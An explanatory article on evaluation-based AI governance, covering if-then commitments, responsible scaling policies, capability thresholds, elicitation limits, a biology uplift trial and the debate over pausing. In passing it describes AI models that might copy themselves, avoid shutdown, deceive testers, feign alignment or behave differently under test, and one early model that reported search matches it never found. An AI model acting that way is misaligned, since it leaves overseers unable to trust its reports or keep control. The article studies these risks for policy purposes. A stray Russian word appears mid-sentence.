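# Evaluation-based governance: tying AI obligations to the results of model evaluations

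## How a test result can trigger an obligation

Evaluation-based governance is an approach to regulating artificial intelligence in which tests of a model determine what its developer must do next. A developer or regulator specifies in advance a worrying test result and the duty it would trigger, such as adding safeguards, informing the government or stopping training. The duty does not apply until a model produces that result. The approach took shape in 2023 and 2024, mostly in voluntary policies that AI companies wrote for themselves. Other names for it include "if-then commitments", "responsible scaling" and, in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, "evals-based rules and norms" ("evals" is short for evaluations).

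Developers need such tests because they do not know in advance what a new model will be able to do. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that general-purpose models tend to pick up abilities their makers neither intended nor foresaw. Many of these abilities are useful, but some, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or helping to build weapons, could do great harm.

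*Safety standards*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives a simple example: if an AI system can replicate autonomously, its developer must spend at least 5% of the training costs on information-security audits, over one month, before deploying it. Anyone applying this rule must specify six things. The first is the harm they fear, here presumably a system that spreads copies of itself beyond anyone's control. The second is the ability that makes the harm possible, which is the capability threshold. The third is a test that stands in for that ability, since it would be irresponsible to release a system to see whether it spreads. The fourth is a rule for interpreting the score, including how many tasks the system must complete, at what success rate, and with how much help. The fifth is the duty itself, and the sixth is the person or body with the authority to declare that the duty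 has begun.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the published frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority.

### A worked example: the expert adviser

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023, worked through one rule in full in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. The rule addresses the risk of mass killing with a chemical or biological weapon. Few people know how to make such a weapon, and very few of them would want to. But an expert might be able to coach a novice remotely through messages and photographs, and a model that could do the same would make that help available to anyone with access to it.

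Karnofsky calls the threshold a "tripwire". A model reaches it when its advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. According to the footnotes, "substantial" might mean more than 10%, and the person would probably have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise. Karnofsky leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic.

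The most direct test would be to tell determined novices to make the weapon, give half of them the model, and see who succeeds. That is obviously out of the question, so Karnofsky describes a series of cheaper substitutes, each less like the real task. Participants could attempt laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps but use a harmless stand-in. A human expert could impersonate a future model and answer novices' questions over a chat service. This would not test any existing model, but the transcripts would show where novices get stuck, and testers could write quick automated questions about those points. Plain question sets in chemistry and biology are the cheapest option, and in 2024 they were the most common kind of test.

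A model that does worse on such a question set than a person with a search engine is unlikely to make a good adviser, because answering questions is easier than guiding a novice through months of laboratory work. A high score is much harder to interpret, because being able to answer biology questions does not imply being able to run a laboratory. The developer can therefore carry on after a low score, but a high score means only that the test cannot rule out the danger. To deal with this, Anthropic set a low threshold when testing its Claude 3 models and treated reaching it as a reason to consult experts and read through transcripts, according to a passage that Karnofsky quotes. A developer can also build in a buffer, so that the duty begins when a model seems to be near the tripwire, even if nobody has shown that it has crossed it.

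Even the low score is only as good as the elicitation behind it, that is, the testers' effort to bring out everything the model can do. A model may fail because nobody prompted it well or gave it the right tools. (It may also succeed because it memorised similar questions during training.)

Once a model has the tripwire capability, two requirements apply in Karnofsky's example. The developer may deploy the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting the dangerous advice out of it. The developer may также store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who holds the weights can undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should not deploy the model or even keep it, which in practice probably means pausing development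 at the first warning signs. A "red team" tests the deployment safeguards by trying to break them, and the safeguards are sufficient only if the team fails. For security, companies had guidelines from the research organisation RAND on which kinds of attacker a given level of protection should stop.

Under the voluntary policies of the time, the developer ran the tests, interpreted them, and decided whether a result triggered an obligation. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to show results to their boards, and both wrote about outside audits. Karnofsky thought the scheme would probably depend on qualified external auditors and regulation in the long run.

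### Compute, capability or risk

In this example, a capability triggers the duty. A rule-maker could instead tie the duty to something easier to measure or closer to the harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares these options.

The easy measure is compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Developers know this figure early, often before training starts. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations may pose "systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate it, report serious incidents and secure it. A 2023 American executive order, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, set reporting duties at 10^26 operations. But compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and an even rougher guide to how much harm it might cause. Koessler and colleagues would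 use it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but not to decide whether a company may release one.

Thresholds at the other end are set on risk itself, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm. Older industries already use such thresholds. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours, and British nuclear regulators consider it unacceptable for a plant to expose a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000. In principle, Koessler and colleagues prefer this kind of threshold because it refers directly to what people care about. But risk is hard to estimate. Testers can examine a model's capabilities directly, whereas risk also depends on how many people would misuse the model, how able they are, and how well society has prepared. There is little record of past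 accidents to learn from. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on would-be attackers.

A formula in Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, makes the difficulty concrete. For any one route to harm,

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from each success. The risk due to AI is this product with AI minus the same product without it, summed over all the routes. A test of the model helps mainly with P. The other two terms depend on criminals and their victims, and the available figures are poor. For cybercrime the paper starts from an estimate of about $500 billion in damage a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion,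 so the baseline is uncertain by a factor of ten before AI enters the calculation. For biological weapons the paper found the evidence too thin to support any number.

Koessler and colleagues propose that companies decide how much risk is tolerable, work out the level of capability at which a model would exceed it, and use that capability threshold to trigger obligations. They want risk estimates to inform the threshold but not determine it, because the estimates are still so unreliable.

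In practice, companies have based thresholds on both capability and expected harm. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks describes what a model can do, such as automate an entire operation against reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold applies when a model helps attackers enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues observe that the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

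### From proposal to company policy, 2023–24

*Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, a conference talk by Beth Barnes (2023), already had the main elements of this approach. Barnes led work at ARC Evals, which later became METR, on whether a language model could copy itself to new servers, acquire money and avoid shutdown. Barnes suggested that developers could agree to put sufficient safeguards in place if a model reached a given threshold. The danger was not hard to rule out at that point. When OpenAI's text-davinci-003 was asked to improve the code that let it use a computer, it searched a file, got a blank result, and then summarized matches it had not found.

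In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes described how test results could feed into decisions about training, deployment and security. They wrote that sufficiently concerning results should delay a planned training run or pause one already under way. They did not say how concerning the results had to be, and they left open whether results should "inform (or bind)" the decision. The company policies that followed went further by tying particular results to particular duties.

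Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on 19 September 2023, was the first such policy (Anthropic, 2023). It drew on work by ARC Evals and the researcher Paul Christiano. It dealt only with catastrophes, which it defined as events on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model. The policy was built around a scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous germs. It set separate precautions for possessing a model and for letting people use it.

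| Level | What the model can do | Required to store the weights | Required to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Plainly no risk of catastrophe, like a chess program | Nothing | Nothing |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be of practical use | Security against opportunistic attackers; tests for signs of ASL-3 | Usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests, a published model card |
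| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows low-level autonomy | Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to defeat, and that states can defeat only at significant expense | Strong misuse prevention; intensive expert red-teaming |
| ASL-4 | Anthropic to define before training ASL-3 models | As yet undefined | As yet undefined |

Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. The ASL-3 threshold for autonomy was a 50% overall success rate on a list of tasks. The misuse test had no numerical threshold, and the company was still developing it with biosecurity experts. To allow for later improvements, a model counted as ASL-3 if it could reach either standard with extra work costing less than 1% of its training cost. Anthropic's central promise was to pause scaling, or delay releasing new models, whenever it could build models whose safety requirements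 it could not yet meet.

Testing takes time, and a model can keep improving between tests. Anthropic's answer, which Karnofsky quotes at length, was to schedule tests by compute. The company would test at every fourfold increase in "effective compute", roughly training computation adjusted for better methods, and aim for the tests to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the dangerous level. If a model passes the trigger point just after one round of tests, the next round comes at four times that compute. The model is then still short of the dangerous level by a factor of 1.5, so training can continue for a while as the testers work. This assumes that a developer can convert a margin of ability into a margin of compute.

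A week after Anthropic's policy took effect, METR, then called ARC Evals, published a general description of what an RSP should contain. It said a developer should specify which capabilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue. A good policy would cover the limits, the protections, the evaluations, the response if a model exceeds the limits, and some way for outsiders to check. METR meant this as a first step that companies could take on their own, not as a substitute for regulation.

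OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, it graded models low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk, after safeguards were in place. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its remaining risk was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. A model with a dangerous capability could therefore still be released if safeguards lowered its score enough. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed in 2024, with "Critical Capability Levels" and early-warning tests meant to alert the company before a model reached them. The first version set these triggers but did not specify which safeguards each level required, leaving the company to choose them case by case.

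At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write policies of this sort. They would set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", explain what they would do if a model reached them, and in the extreme case not develop or deploy the model at all. Koessler and colleagues note that signatories could define their thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the deployment setting. A company could therefore sign without accepting that a test result should trigger anything.

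Four more companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated December 2025) counts twelve companies with published policies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. Anterola and colleagues still used that count in July 2026. Not all twelve practise evaluation-based governance in the full sense. Nine have capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories of the Seoul commitments that had published no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

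Some of this is no longer purely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and comply with a framework describing how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. METR's excerpts show that developers still set the thresholds themselves in both cases.

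## Arguments for evaluation triggers and for other approaches

Supporters and critics of evaluation triggers mostly agree that a future AI model could be too dangerous to build with today's safeguards. They disagree about whether developers should be allowed to continue development until a test gives evidence of such a model.

### The case for waiting for evidence

Karnofsky argues for conditional duties because strong precautions are expensive and nobody knows when dangerous abilities will arrive or which model will have them first. Under a conditional duty, a developer knows what precautions it will need and has a reason to start work on them early, but can carry on as before with a model that never comes near the threshold. The dangerous abilities may also come with very useful ones. METR expected skill at developing bioweapons to arrive alongside skill at medical research, and would let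 a developer keep such a model in service if it could prevent both misuse and theft.

METR hoped evaluation triggers would win over both people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it was too early to worry. If the tests are accurate, development stops if the first group is right about the danger and continues if the second group is right. Karnofsky similarly argued in 2023 that conditional pausing could attract a much broader consensus than immediate pausing, and that this consensus would make good regulation easier to get. Readers quote the passage in the discussion under his 2026 essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

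METR also gave two practical reasons. A company that has to write down which capabilities it cannot yet handle learns which protections to work on first. When governments regulate, they can start from tests that companies have already tried and hire the people who ran them.

METR did not think voluntary policies would be enough. In October 2023, after readers complained, it edited its statement to avoid implying that a conditional pause was as good as an immediate one that the whole world would reliably keep. Paul Christiano went further in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), arguing that governments with the same view of the risk should already be adopting rules that would often lead to pauses, such as requiring better protections before anyone trained a larger model than any that existed. Karnofsky's ideal, in *We're Not Ready* (2023), was a pause that would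 end only when it was clear how to go somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and that would resume before anyone went beyond that point. Karnofsky thought it might be right for the world to spend decades this way. These supporters therefore defended conditional duties largely as something that people less worried than themselves could accept.

Katja Grace, a researcher who wants the public to hear more about the costs of unchecked AI development, thinks the concern about slowing harmless models is misplaced. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she argues that the stakes of regulating too much are tiny compared with those of regulating too little. She also sees little risk that a society that stopped AI development would fail to restart it for an extremely long time.

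Karnofsky cares about how burdensome the requirements are because he sees no broad political will to treat AI like nuclear power, and he thinks asking for too much can backfire. One reader of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that AI companies are partly responsible for this lack of will, and that there would be more support for a pause if their leaders told the public that one was possible and desirable.

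### When a pause should begin and end

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, argued in 2023 that conditional duties were the best way to get a pause. Anyone who wants a pause presumably has some idea of what would justify ending it, and can ask for the policy to include that condition. Someone with no such condition wants a permanent stop, which Hubinger considered unrealistic at the time. Even a permanent stop could be written as a threshold with safety requirements that no developer can meet. Hubinger also thought that companies and governments would give up future gains more readily than present ones, so they would accept strict terms for models that did not yet exist.

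Under the plan, companies would first promise to stop scaling when a model produced certain evaluation results. Governments would then make those promises binding on every developer, including any that had refused to make them. The early tests would check only whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried. Hubinger believed that testers could determine this reliably if they worked carefully and gave the model extra training to bring out its abilities.

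If a model might be able to seize control from people, its developer would also need to show that the model would not try. Nobody knew how to test for that. Hubinger wanted policies to say explicitly that this test was still missing until researchers could check whether they understood a model's internal workings, and wanted scaling to stop if they could not do this in time.

Some readers disputed that a pause was a vague demand. An open letter from the Future of Life Institute had asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and Hubinger asked what would happen after that. One reader answered that the moratorium should continue until countries had agreed on acceptable scaling policies, which is close to Hubinger's own view of how a pause should end.

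Hubinger and the reader disagreed mainly about what developers could do in the meantime. Hubinger would let them continue until a test result required them to stop. This assumes that the next models are safe enough to build, and that models will trigger a stop before they become catastrophic. Hubinger said it would be very surprising if the next generation threatened human survival, and expected dangerous abilities to rise together, so that several early warnings would appear at once, but admitted that the dangerous abilities might then also arrive at once. The reader did not trust anyone's intuition enough to put the risk below 1% for each tenfold increase in computation, and a 1% risk means an expected 80 million deaths.

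Getting a company to promise a conditional pause may not be easier. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, points out that the company has to promise to act on ambiguous evidence, which companies tend not to do. Irving had in mind evidence that depends partly on how rivals would behave, and a test score is less ambiguous than that. But a high score that only fails to rule out danger is still ambiguous.

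A commenter on Christiano's post was more hopeful. The commenter did not know whether a long conditional pause was feasible, even with evidence of danger, but thought good safety standards and strong evidence together would make such a pause much more likely.

Hubinger's plan needed governments to act. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one defender of the original idea wrote that the idea had always depended heavily on regulation, which had become extremely unlikely. A critic there thought the whole effort had wasted people and money. The critic roughly estimated that about 60% of the field's talent and funding had moved into building evaluations and commitments, when people could have been asking governments for direct limits on the computation used in training. Other participants thought that estimate was too high. One of them had seen almost no political support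 for direct limits either, and thought the disappointing politics had hurt the movement for an immediate pause even more than the original idea.

### How much risk is acceptable

Siméon Campos, who was working on AI standards for European and international bodies, made a different criticism in 2023, that the companies had skipped the first step of risk management. In other dangerous industries, an operator first states how much risk it will tolerate. It then looks systematically for what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how severe each failure would be, and makes changes until the risk is within that limit.

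An RSP starts at a later step, with a list of capabilities to watch for. Campos gave the example of a threshold that refers to most people with a life-sciences degree being able to make a bioweapon. Without a stated limit on risk, there is no way to tell whether a model that enabled only 10% of them would be acceptable.

Campos wanted companies to use tests to monitor risks that they had already identified and assessed. Testing for a fixed list of dangers will not reveal one that nobody listed, and Campos noted that engineers at Chernobyl had not thought their accident was possible. Campos also asked some forecasters and safety researchers about a model at Anthropic's ASL-3 level. They put the yearly chance of it causing human extinction at several percent, and up to 5%. This was an informal poll of acquaintances, so the numbers deserve little weight, but people who hold such views will not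 consider "responsible scaling" a fair description.

Campos suggested the name "voluntary safety commitments" instead, and also proposed that an independent panel publish estimates, such as the chance that Russia or China would steal an ASL-3 model in a given year.

Defenders of capability thresholds usually argue, as Koessler and colleagues did, that risk estimates are still too unreliable. Campos argued that being unable to show that a risk is acceptably low is itself a failure and a reason to hold back. Campos also pointed out that nuclear engineers faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they had few accidents to learn from, and got better at estimating risk by doing it. The comparison is weaker than Campos suggested, because engineers can measure how often pumps and valves fail, but no one can measure a terrorist's intentions that way.

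Campos's sharpest criticism was of a clause METR had suggested for these policies. It would let a developer continue past its own limits if it believed that its rivals' scaling posed an unacceptable risk and it had run out of other ways to prevent it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. METR worried that cautious developers would otherwise slow down while reckless ones rushed ahead. Campos called this a "white knight clause" and thought it nullified the commitment, because no AI company considers itself the bad guy. Such a clause weakens the commitment most when competition is strongest. A government could avoid this problem, at least within its own borders, by placing the same duty on every developer.

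### The case for stopping sooner

Others object to waiting at all. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, gave its reasons in two essays in late November and early December 2026. Alek Westover's essay *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026) criticises a related but stricter scheme than the evaluation trigger. Under that scheme, a developer must halt development unless it convinces outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control.

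Westover compares a company's plan to stop later to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is should brake earlier, because the brakes may not work as well as expected. A company that stops at the last moment may already hold a model, or the recipe for one, that somebody else can steal and use. Stopping that late also leaves very little time for negotiations between countries. Other companies and governments have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, whereas stopping now shows that a company is serious.

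The early policies included measures against some of these problems. Anthropic's storage requirements help prevent theft if the security holds, and its early-warning tests help the company stop in time if it has correctly judged how much warning it needs. Neither measure makes the company's promise easier for others to believe.

Westover's other main worry is false reassurance. Nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on contestable judgements under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies might carry on much as before with official approval. One of Hubinger's critics raised a related concern in 2023, that a long list of passed tests could make people think they understand AI systems better than they do. The critic compared this to the neuroscience of attention, where researchers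 keep measuring reaction times and brain activity because they can, but admit in private that they still have little idea what attention is. Hubinger replied that capability tests already worked and that policies should openly admit the lack of tests for a model's intentions. That is a reasonable answer for weak models, which are safe because they cannot do much harm.

In 2025 a proposal for "retroactive if-then commitments" used the supporters' own method to argue for a pause. It was based on a hypothetical commitment, made in 2020, to stop if AI showed deceptive or misaligned behaviour, or pretended to be aligned with its developers' wishes. Models have since done such things, or nearly done them. Under the proposal, developers should therefore act as if they had made the commitment, and pause at least until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and these are in place. The proposal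 included near misses because, it argued, developers should restrict a system when it looks potentially dangerous, without waiting for certainty.

The list's weakness is that it was written after the events, so its author could choose conditions that models were known to have met. Some behaviour that would have sounded alarming in 2020 may also be a poor sign of danger, since a model can deceive its testers and still be unable to do much damage. Karnofsky's tripwire, by contrast, refers to a specific way of killing large numbers of people. But the proposal highlights how quickly people get used to results that would once have worried them, and one purpose of setting thresholds in advance is to prevent this.

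Stephen Casper and co-authors argued in 2025 that demanding strong evidence before regulating can delay action. A trigger agreed in advance avoids part of this problem because people settle beforehand what will count as evidence. But the duty still does not apply until the result comes in, and if the threshold demands something close to proof that a model could cause a catastrophe, the rule itself causes the delay. This objection applies much less to a rule that requires safeguards unless the developer can rule out the danger, and duties to test and report can apply before there is any sign of danger.

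Westover thinks the evidence is already sufficient, citing a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and embarrassing security failures. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Development would resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and it would then proceed as slowly as possible without losing the race. Lifland believes that making the risk very small will take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter, so a slowdown in one country is unlikely to be enough.

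Lifland was answering Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whose *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on how developers build AI. In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. That is also a conditional commitment, though the quoted passage does not specify what evidence would lead Anthropic to stop.

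In *Against SURA*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2026) argues for pausing late if a global pause, which he would prefer, cannot be achieved. The leading safety-minded companies might be only a few months ahead of their rivals. He would have them use that lead at the last possible moment, when very advanced AI could help with the research needed to make its successors safe. A company that stopped earlier might use up its lead while AI could give it much less help. Irving replies that a company could stop early without giving up the race. It could pause its work on capabilities, move staff to safety research and products, and resume training if the others did not follow.

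Other proposals would slow AI down without relying on a test of danger. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power, subject to independent audits, and shift much of that power from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration in which AI improves AI, by a year. They do not expect this to be enough, and would use the year to establish something more durable. An auditor could check compliance with the cap without deciding whether any model was dangerous.

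The choice between these approaches depends heavily on whether evaluations can show in time that a model has crossed a threshold, and whether developers then do what they said they would.

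## Whether evaluations can show that a threshold has been crossed

A model that breaks into a computer network during a test has shown that it has the skill to do so. If it fails, it may lack the skill, or the testers may not have found the right way to prompt it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) says that a test can therefore establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities, but not an upper bound. A developer needs an upper bound to justify continuing without extra safeguards.

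Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Others had already written about the limits of testing, including Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research, in the essay *We need a Science of Evals*.

### What a failed test leaves open

A clear example of poor elicitation comes from 2024. In a set of hacking tests called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Another team, Project Naptime, then gave the same model better software to work with, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. If a rule had set the threshold at 50%, the developer's duties would have depended on which team ran the test.

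Whether testers need to find a model's absolute limit depends on the danger. To rule out misuse, they only need to get more out of the model than an attacker could. A developer can help by giving them a version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests and letting them train it further on dangerous tasks, while the public gets only a monitored version. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work in principle, though they thought the tests of 2024 fell well short. The testers lose their advantage if someone steals the weights or the company publishes them, and a government with its own experts might outdo them anyway.

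When the concern is that a model might act on its own, testers cannot judge their work by whether they outdo a human attacker. The model might use abilities that no tester managed to bring out, and Barnett and Thiergart know of no way to show that the elicitation was good enough. Models may also behave differently in tests than in use.

Even with perfect elicitation, an evaluation measures only performance on the test task, which stands in for the real harm. Failing the test rules out the harm only if causing it requires the ability to do the task, and passing proves the danger only if that ability is enough to cause the harm. Few tests meet both conditions. The biology question sets in Karnofsky's example come close to meeting the first but not the second.

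### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

In May 2025 Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in its own policy without having established that a model had crossed the threshold for them. These safeguards are meant for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. They included classifiers, which are separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for material on chemical and biological weapons.

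In February 2026, when Anthropic revised its policy and dropped its promise to pause, it wrote that its thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results were not enough to show that the risk was high. The company had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

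Anthropic did not name the trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind. The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found. Even if Anthropic meant a different trial, this one shows why a large and careful experiment can fail to settle the question.

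The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet without AI. The other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. Participants worked alone in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their tasks together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless stand-in. Nobody told them which materials to use or how to proceed, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

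Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2%), against 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, this is weak evidence that AI did not help. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

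Other results from the trial are weak evidence of a modest benefit from AI. People with AI did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it), and more of them reached almost every intermediate step. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

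*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by contrast, used computer-based tests and found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding problems from about 5% to over 17%. Novices can evidently get better answers from a model and still struggle with laboratory work.

A developer could not safely conclude from the laboratory trial that its next model is harmless. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image to the model. A more skilled or determined group might have done better. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the trial was running, and the paper came out six months after the last session. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

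### Acting on an uncertain result

How a rule treats unclear results matters a great deal, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose 10% of new models have a dangerous capability, and a test flags 90% of the models that have it but also wrongly flags 20% of those that do not.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models have a dangerous capability. A test flags 90 of them and clears the other 10. Of the 900 models without it, the test flags 180 and clears 720. So 90 of the 270 flagged models, or one in three, have the capability. Of the 730 cleared models, 10 have it, or about 1.4%.

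In general, if p is the share of models with the capability, s the share of those that the test flags, and f the share of harmless models that it flags,

P(capable, if flagged) = ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]

P(capable, if cleared) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

One rule might require safeguards unless the test has ruled out the capability, while another might require them only once someone has proved that the model has it. A one-in-three chance that the model has the capability is not proof, so this test alone would never trigger safeguards under the second rule.

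| Rule (invented figures, 1,000 models) | Models given safeguards | Harmless models among them | Capable models left without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act unless ruled out | 270 | 180 | 10 |
| Act only if proven | 0 | 0 | 100 |

More testing helps only somewhat. If a second test had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, a model flagged by both would have the capability 69% of the time, which might still not convince a reluctant government. In practice the mistakes are often related, because testers who lack the right tools will miss the same ability twice.

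Treating a capability as "ruled out" also requires a limit on the acceptable risk that a model has it. If that limit is 1%, even a model that passes the test exceeds it, because it still has a 1.4% chance of having the capability, so all 1,000 models need safeguards. Poor elicitation makes a pass even weaker evidence. If the test caught only half of the capable models, a model that passed would have a 6.5% chance of having the capability. This chance also rises as AI improves. With the original test, it would be 11% if half of all new models were capable. A developer that keeps using the same test should therefore be less reassured by a pass with each generation.

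Which rule is better depends on how great a burden the safeguards impose. If they would prevent the harm completely, applying them to a flagged model is worthwhile whenever the harm is more than three times as great as the burden. For a cleared model, the harm would have to be at least 73 times as great. A filter on dangerous biology questions is easily worthwhile for a flagged model if the harm is a mass killing. A pause of several years is a far greater burden, and people disagree about how much greater, so they will also disagree about whether the same one-in-three chance justifies it.

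### Precaution, margins, stated assumptions and access

Anthropic in effect followed the "act unless ruled out" rule in 2025. It reported that the cost was reasonable but doubted that this would hold at higher levels. According to a RAND report it cited, the security needed to stop the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act, but its own uncertainty made its case weak. Precaution therefore works well when one company can afford the safeguards by itself, but much less well when the duty is expensive or needs other people's agreement.

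A regulator that takes the precautionary route may also have to justify the burden it imposes. Under European Union law, a measure must be suitable for its aim and no more restrictive than necessary, and its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit. Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* that regulators have little guidance on how to apply these requirements to AI tests. In the invented example, the strict rule puts safeguards on 90 dangerous models but also on 180 harmless ones, and a regulator cannot judge whether the benefit justifies the burden without some estimate of the harm.

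A safety margin like the one Karnofsky suggested works only if a milder ability appears before the dangerous one, and early enough for testers to notice. Barnett and Thiergart see no good reason to assume either condition will hold. A dangerous ability could emerge between two rounds of tests, or it could appear at the same time as the milder one because the same advance produced both.

Margins measured in computation are also hard to set because developers keep finding ways to do more with less computation. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, far below outside estimates. A developer can adjust its figures for better methods, as Anthropic's original policy did, but the adjustment is hardest to estimate when methods are improving quickly. A wide margin is still better than none,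 although nobody knows how wide it should be.

Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes that regulators require developers to list the assumptions behind their tests and defend them to outside experts. A developer would have to explain, for example, why it believes it has considered every important route to harm, that its test tasks are good stand-ins, and that its testers brought out the model's full ability. If the experts were not satisfied, development would stop, even for a model that had passed every test.

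This rule would make it much harder to present a weak test as proof of safety, but it would also be very demanding. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to defend these assumptions for misuse, but they see no current way to defend them for models that act on their own. Applied strictly, their proposal would stop the development of powerful models until the science improved, which is close to what advocates of a pause want.

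Better access for outside testers would reduce the errors themselves. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that these testers often get little information and only days to work. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, so the paper sets out three levels:

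| Level | Access to the model | Information | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read the answers | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
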